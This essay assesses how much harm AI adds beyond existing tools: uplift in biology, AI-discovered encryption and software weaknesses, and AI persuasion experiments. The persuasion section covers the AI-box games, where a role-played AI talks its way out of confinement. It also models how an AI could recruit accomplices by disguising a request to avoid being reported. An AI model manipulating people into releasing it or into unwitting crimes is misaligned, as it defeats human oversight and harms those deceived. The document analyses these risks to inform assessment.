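People with scientific training may be a greater concern than novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists among its members. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a researcher at a US Army laboratory. People like these already have practical skill and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge from a neighbouring field, which a language model is good at supplying.

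The case for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber experts. In an invented example, ten experts and 1,000 novices each try to carry out an attack. Each expert has a 10% chance of success and each novice 0.1%, so each group would produce one success on average. If AI doubles both chances, it adds an average of one success in each group. If it doubles only the experts' chances, a trial with novices would show no uplift and miss all the added harm. The argument depends largely on the real numbers, which nobody knows.

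The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps experts or novices more. Several of the experts who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded independently that the model helps most in areas the user knows least about. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. In tests of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise, and more skill at questioning the model, got more out of it.

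A trained virologist may learn little from AI about viruses but a good deal about chemistry, and she knows enough about laboratory work in general to distrust an answer that sounds too easy. Trained people working outside their speciality would therefore have more to gain than either complete novices or leading specialists.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures uplift for experts. METR's post, by a co-author of the Active Site trial, explains why such a trial would be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and dangerous work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so a fair comparison might require each to do matched tasks with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with ten of their novices, who alternated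 between the two conditions.

### What later models change

The system card for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, contains the strongest written result so far. Six PhD-level biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

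In September Anthropic reported a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 in that model's system card. This time the specialists did slightly better than the generalists, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

Neither exercise directly measured how much AI improved the teams' work. Every team had AI, so the comparison with unaided work rests on the graders' estimates and the participants' opinions. With five or six teams, one unusually good biologist could change the ranking. The plans also had a beneficial purpose, and the teams did not carry them out.

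The plans were worse when the purpose was harmful. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, and asked them to devise a catastrophic biological attack. Scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Some of the company's science fellows attempted a similar design with Mythos 5.1, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

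The company nevertheless treats both models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, so it applies filters and other protections. It says it is hard to be confident either way. Some of the judgments rest on very few people. Three chemistry experts tested Mythos 5.1, and two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero.

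No public laboratory trial has yet compared these later models with an internet-only control group. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes new trials about every six months, with quicker written tests in between. It argues that finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and that adding another model to an existing trial would be fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed.

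Larger samples are possible, at least outside the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared a pre-release model with the internet, using 527 teams of non-experts working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. A laboratory trial with several hundred people would be much more likely to detect a moderate effect than one with 153.

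Developers are also building tests that look more like everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which agents must interpret raw experimental data. According to OpenAI, older tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures common in daily lab work. The new tasks measure the agent's own judgment but not how much a person gains from using it.

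Automation may eventually remove the need for some of the skills a user lacks. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. But the person who requests an experiment from such a laboratory no longer needs those people's skills. The published demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells, and did not test whether a novice could use the system to do dangerous work.

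## Discoveries that were not public before

The biology trials measure how much models help people use knowledge that is already published. When a model discovers something new, people with only the internet cannot find it by searching, so Noah Smith's comparison with a search engine fails.

Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859.

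A better baseline for a discovery is the date when somebody would have made it without AI. If a model finds a weakness in 2026 that human experts would have found in 2036, the marginal harm is the damage attackers do because the finding came ten years early, minus the damage defenders prevent by learning of it early. If a spy agency or a criminal group already knew of the weakness and kept it secret, the AI finding might do more good than harm.

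### Weaknesses in encryption now in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used method, a computer multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. RSA-2048 uses a product of about 617 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a way to find the primes from a number that size. Nobody has proved that finding them must be hard, either. People trust such methods because experts have tried and failed to break them, but a more capable attacker could succeed.

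On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies had already told the US government. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods that the US standards agency, NIST, chose to resist quantum computers. Those machines could in principle do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers.

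*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the first official comment had come three days earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, in a statement with two other US agencies, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the finding on December 3. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thought it would remain a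 matter for national security.

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048 (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). The NSA's guidance is consistent with this report, since it suggests a longer version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet. Other common methods could still be affected, such as the elliptic curve signatures that protect Bitcoin wallets, although no public evidence shows that the findings could expose a wallet's key. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break an algorithm completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it. Until someone does, outsiders cannot estimate how much harm the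 discovery could do.

The secrecy has also done harm. Bitcoin fell by about 15% in a day, although nobody had reported an attack. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a US official told people not to hoard food. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major computer upgrade, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak.

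Two companies made such discoveries separately, within months of each other, which matters for measuring marginal harm. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, neither company's model added much to what the other's could do, but without either model the weaknesses might have stayed hidden for years. A post-AI baseline that included the other company's model would then miss nearly all of the change that AI made.

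### A separate result on lattices

On November 30, Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of cryptography, and many people confused the two disclosures. The papers are about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem to be hard even for quantum computers. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such problems being hard. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster but gives an attacker more structure to try to exploit.

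An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For the family of lattices in question, the number of steps grows roughly as

steps ≈ n^(c × log₂ n) = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²)

where n is the size of each structured piece and c stands for everything that does not depend on n. If c were 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². So for very large n the new method wins easily.

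However, the standards keep n at 256. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. In the simplified formula, that puts c above 15, far from 1. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation than this one and are still far from practical. The attack also requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

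The group nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether improvements will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

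CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommends that organisations already using the new standards do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is more likely to expose data than the attack is.

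CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. They are only slightly faster than exponential, but they use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. A result in pure theory can therefore help an attacker even if nobody was looking for a way to attack anything.

### Flaws in software

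Programs contain many mistakes, so attackers seldom need new mathematics. For example, a program might fail to check the length of a message, allowing an overlong one to overwrite part of the computer's memory with the attacker's instructions. Flaws unknown to a program's maker are especially useful to attackers because no fix exists.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other is a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects systems in use. Anthropic adds that it had shown at the model's launch that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software by itself. OpenAI claims at least as much for Astra in the description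 quoted earlier in connection with open models. In November, according to Newsroom America, Google DeepMind researchers reported that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in systems that use 1,024-bit RSA.

Such findings vary greatly in how easily people can confirm them, and a complete attack is the simplest to check. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key and signs messages. Testers can similarly confirm a software flaw by attacking a copy of the program on their own computer. A count of suspected flaws that nobody has tested this way is a poor measure of the danger, because some may be false alarms and others may be impossible to exploit.

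Nobody can check a small improvement to an impractical attack by running it. Researchers can write a proof that a computer verifies, as they do for new mathematics, but the computer only confirms the theorem as stated. Green observes that human experts often still have to check that the statement means what it should.

### From a finding to harm

A finding harms people only if someone turns it into a working method. An attacker must also obtain that method, or develop it independently, and use it against a system that people depend on before its owner repairs it. The 2026 findings reached different stages of this process.

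| Finding | Working attack | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK signatures | Yes, on a weaker version | No |
| Shortened AES | Improved method only | No, people use the full version |
| Structured lattices | No, far too slow | Yes |
| The December weaknesses | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Software flaws | Yes, in many cases | Yes |

ML-KEM already protects connections in Chrome and Safari, so the lattice attack is harmless mainly because it is so slow. The HAWK attack works much better but has harmed no one. Software flaws are the most immediate concern, because a model that can both find a flaw and write the attack removes a step that used to require a skilled person. Models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests.

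People still control every stage, but different people control different stages. Developers decide what to test and who may use the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the December findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards against requests for new attacks on common encryption. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Governments can intervene too. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the companies halt their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work.

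None of them controls whether other people's computers get repaired, which is up to software makers and millions of owners. If a method leaks, switching off the model that found it doesn't help, because the weakness is still there and people can use the method without the model. This is a serious gap in the argument from dependence.

The possible damage depends on where the flaw is. A flaw in one company's program might expose that company's customers. A practical way to break a common encryption method would expose banks, hospitals and private messages in many countries at once. That could be a catastrophe, though it is hard to see how it would cause extinction without something else going wrong.

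### Whether defenders benefit first

The developers reply that they find weaknesses early so that defenders have time to act. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter that called this period the "defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its older encryption. A weakness in a method like HAWK is easy to avoid if it is discovered before anyone adopts the method.

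The reply is sound as long as the defenders have the model first and finish their repairs before anyone else catches up. Suppose that the share of systems still unrepaired halves every h months, and that attackers make the same discovery after m months. Then

share still exposed = (1/2)^(m/h)

| Unrepaired share halves every | Attackers catch up in 3 months | Attackers catch up in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
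| 1 month | 13% | 0.02% |
| 6 months | 71% | 25% |
| 24 months | 92% | 71% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the same head start can be long enough for phones that update automatically but nearly useless for old machinery in a water plant. They leave out attackers who learn about a flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one.

Encryption seems to fall at both ends of the table. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems to it in the first half of 2027. But Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish.

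Attackers are unlikely to need that long. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (June 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the timeline "is not years, it is months". According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the August letter also gave organisations only months to prepare and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses. These are all forecasts, and the companies that signed the letter sell AI for defence. But according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only research labs, and Soghoian thinks a ban on their cryptographic work would be unwise and ineffective.

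The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now, to decrypt once they are able to. New encryption protects only what people send after adopting it, so adversaries could still decrypt the copies they have already taken.

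## Whether AI persuades people better than people do

A program with no body can still act in the world by persuading, paying or deceiving people. Smith replied that cults and despots already do this without machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. The right way to judge marginal harm is therefore to compare AI with a skilled human persuader.

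### The AI-box games

In the best-known early test, in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of the AI himself. He was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. A volunteer played the gatekeeper, and the two typed to each other for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused to let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out.

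The players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else knows how Yudkowsky did it. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* notes that all five opponents had approached him, so they were hardly typical guards. The rules he wrote after the second game also give the gatekeeper sole power over the release and forbid consulting friends, which a real guard could do. Yudkowsky seems right to call the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that a person sometimes talked another person out of a firm resolution when very little was at stake, but they are almost no evidence of what a machine could do.

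### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested real models against much better opponents. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, recruited online and paid about £12 an hour.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then paired them with an AI model or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which. The two exchanged typed messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. If average agreement ends at 50 in the control group and at 60 among participants who talked to debaters, the debaters have moved opinion by 10 points.

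| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Pay per hour | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | £12 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | £140 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | £24 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | £30 | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | 43 | 8 more hours, with the AI | £30 | 9.7 |
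| AI models | – | – | – | about 13 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the ten positions by vote. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus on each conversation, based on how close they came to matching the AI.

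AI moved opinion further than every human group did. It beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 6.1. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, while AI averaged 13.9 in those experiments.

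### What the second experiment added

The coached debaters came back for the second experiment with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and look through their own earlier conversations to find out how far each one had moved the other person. At any point in an old conversation they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of this they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The gaps in the table are smaller because its AI figure averages three experiments.)

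In the first experiment, the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

So the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time, and there was no sign of the uncanny power over a listener that the AI-box games suggested to some people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims is what matters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and did as well as the slowed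 AI.

Some of the AI's lead also came from the experiments' rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text, and the persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers would be faster. The experiments also covered only typed conversations between strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive than a debater.

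Subject to those limits, half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looks doubtful, because AI does persuade better than trained people, at least in text. The other half was about getting people to act against their own interests, which is different from changing their minds about a policy.

### How long the effect lasts, and how true the claims are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues.

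Models were more persuasive in conversation than through a written message. Some participants only read a 200-word message that a model had written, while others discussed the issue with the same model. Discussion moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than reading with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52%) more with GPT-4.5. Giving the model information about the participant so that it could tailor its argument added less than half a point on average, a much smaller effect than many people had feared.

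The effect of a single conversation with an AI faded over time, but a small part of it remained after several months. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, the team found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. The 2026 team followed up after 5 to 10 months, when the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither team tested whether regular conversations would build the effect up again.

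In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. Instructing a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that a system tuned in every way for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

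The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. Listeners are still a poor safeguard against falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants felt lied to had almost nothing to do with how many of the persuader's claims were false.

Persuasiveness is also easy to add to a model. The 2025 study trained a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would shift opinion most, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A company can train its own chatbot to refuse to argue for a cause, but it can't control a model that somebody has downloaded and made more persuasive this way.

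### Steering a purchase

Opinions reported on a scale are easy to change because the answers have no consequences for the people giving them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a choice that did have a consequence. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue, which they would receive after the experiment. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but most participants didn't know this. Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

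| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The main comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, is between a chatbot told to persuade and a search page, so it combines two changes. The second row separates them. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference, and almost all of the increase came from telling the model to persuade. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by less than six points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. A model told to hide its intent persuaded fewer people, but only about 15% of participants noticed any bias.

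After the experiment, the researchers offered each participant a dollar in exchange for the book, and roughly two thirds took the dollar. Most people in every group had therefore been choosing between things they valued at less than a dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the rest, so they were no less pleased with their choice. Sponsorship was also assigned at random, so sponsored books were on average no worse than the others. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can steer a choice its user doesn't care much about, but weak evidence about whether it can steer users into choices that would hurt them.

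### How many people would listen

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens before that, when a campaign has to find people willing to listen.

In one of their survey experiments, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points straight afterwards and was still about 5 points up five weeks later. These are shares of people, so they convert directly into a head count. (A 13-point shift on a 0 to 100 scale does not convert this way, because it could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.)

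people moved = users × share who hold the conversation × rise in support

If a million users all had the conversation, 130,000 more of them would support the policy that day and 50,000 more five weeks later.

The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot through advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Even when offered a dollar to chat, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.88%) wrote at least two messages. For comparison, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

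| Share of a million users who have the conversation | Moved the same day | Moved after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 130,000 | 50,000 |
| 8% | 10,400 | 4,000 |
| 0.88% | 1,150 | 440 |

Even the figure in the bottom row may be too high, because it assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants. Chen and colleagues noticed that the paid participants they recruited on the site Prolific engaged more with the chatbot.

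The figures in the table are also total effects, whereas marginal harm is the difference between an AI system's effect and that of existing alternatives. In the same experiment, the chatbot was not measurably more persuasive than a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his views. In a second experiment, it did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, compared seven newer models with campaign advertisements on two issues and found that the models shifted attitudes more.

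Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuades, against $100 for video advertisements. The $100 figure assumes that advertisements are only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey, the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts, while the chatbot figure uses the full effect measured in a survey. The panel's middle guess of 14% would lower the cost of advertisements to about $7 a voter, far below the chatbot's, so the estimates don't reliably show which is cheaper.

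A chatbot can reach people more easily when they already use it, as the readers in the book experiment did to shop. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a Pew survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and reports that some of these chatbots recommended candidates or got facts about voting wrong. A company that wanted to influence opinion through an assistant with millions of regular users would avoid most of the difficulty that Chen and colleagues had on Facebook, as would someone who tampered with the assistant without the company's knowledge.

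### Elections and influence campaigns

If AI persuasion were already powerful outside the laboratory, elections would be a likely place to find it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns in the 2026 US midterms experimented with AI that texts back and forth with voters, sometimes to persuade them. But when people brought political questions to chatbots, they asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on how to vote. Bode and Groome summarise the evidence, which comes from two collections of chatbot conversations that Jonathan Nagler examined. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political.

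Another, older reason for doubt is that campaigns have always struggled to change people's political views. Before Joshua Kalla worked on chatbots, he and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns in general elections had minimal persuasive effects. An AI 50% more persuasive than a canvasser would therefore still have a very small effect.

Covert campaigns have mostly fitted this picture. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts from Russia that had promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The community's website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the front was unusually elaborate, but the campaign "appears to have reached relatively small audiences". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence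 operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that in June the company banned accounts, probably from China, that had produced comments and pictures blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes Russian and Iranian operations that used invented journalists and a think tank as cover.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI increases both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but considers it unsettled whether they change public opinion. That is a fair reading of the evidence, which is incomplete in a way that weakens the sceptics' case. Companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and a campaign that persuaded people quietly would be harder to notice. The operations OpenAI describes also relied heavily on one-way messages such as posts, comments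 and articles, which were less persuasive than conversation in the 2025 experiments. Some covert operators now reportedly use AI to hold conversations with members of the public, and the fact that people ignored earlier posts is a poor guide to whether these conversations will persuade them.

A campaign may also reach people through somebody else's chatbot. Jessica Brandt describes a case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's false claims. Brandt argues that this gives a falsehood more credibility than any social media post could. The people behind the video also don't have to find an audience, because users come to the chatbot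 with questions.

### From an opinion to an act

A system that needed someone to carry a parcel, open an account, leave a door unlocked or keep it switched on would gain nothing from changing that person's opinion alone. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could also get people to act. They had AI models discuss real petitions with 14,779 British adults, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

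Conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the AI's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2, and letting the model choose among all the strategies added 23.7.

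Opinions moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. The AI was getting sympathisers to do something they were already inclined to do. For a harmful act, the corresponding group would be the few people who already sympathise with it, and human recruiters look for them too, which is Smith's point about cults. The experiment gives no reason to think that a chatbot could turn an unwilling person into an accomplice.

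The fourth experiment with human experts measured donations. After talking to an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

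Signing a petition and giving up 21 pence are real acts, but they require little sacrifice. Both teams say that their results may not hold when more is at stake, and neither asked anyone to break the law or risk a serious loss. An experiment that did so would be hard to justify. Applying the petition figures to crimes would be a mistake, because someone who signs a petition has no victim to think about and no fear of arrest.

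Persuasion in the ordinary sense may not be necessary, however. People do illegal work for money, and a system that could pay them would not have to convince them. Deception can also lead people to do things that harm them badly without their ever deciding to accept that harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes, among the operations in which people tried to use Claude, a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. This was misuse directed by human criminals, but the victims of such a fraud act against their own interests, in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant, because they misunderstand the situation.

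Numbers also work differently for recruitment than for elections. To swing an election, someone has to move thousands of people, while a crime may need only one accomplice. On the other hand, everyone who hears the request can report it, as Lee expected some of a machine's recruits to do. Suppose that each person approached has a chance a of agreeing and a chance r of reporting the request, and otherwise ignores it. Then

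chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports = a / (a + r)

Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help with a crime and one in 100 would report the request. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is then 1 in 11, or about 9%. If AI were twice as persuasive as a human recruiter, the chance would rise to about 17%. Halving the number of people who report would have the same effect. A request that looks innocent both increases agreement and reduces reporting. For example, a courier who believes he is delivering printer parts has no reason to call the police. Openly asking people to commit a crime is therefore probably the least promising way for an AI to get one committed.

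The formula assumes that the first report ends the attempt. If nobody connects that report with the system's other conversations, the system can keep asking. A system that talks to many people at once may have found an accomplice before anyone investigates.

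## What many fast copies add

In the persuasion experiments, AI outperformed coached debaters only when it could write more in the same time. Other harms can also grow when AI does more work than people can in the same time, even if no copy of the model is smarter than a person.

A copy here means one running instance of a model, working on its own task. An operator can start as many copies as its servers can run. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an office worker works about 2,000. It may also work faster than a person. If one copy finds a password that works, a program can give it to all the others immediately.

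### From training to a workforce

The computers that train a model can run a great many copies of it afterwards. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the numbers in the model weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six operations compute the model's guess at the next token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. Running the model takes only the first two. With the effort that went into training, the same computers could therefore generate

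tokens = (6 × parameters × training tokens) / (2 × parameters) = 3 × training tokens

The size of the model cancels out. If developers trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the same effort would generate about 90 trillion. Suppose that a copy needs 10 tokens a second to do one person's job. Over a 2,000-hour working year it uses

10 × 3,600 × 2,000 = 72 million tokens

and 90 trillion divided by 72 million is 1.25 million worker-years.

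If the training took three months, the same computers could spend the next three months running about 1.14 million copies day and night. Matching their work would take five million office workers. The operator could instead run a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed. The total output would be the same, but each task would finish sooner, which matters to an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before someone repairs it.

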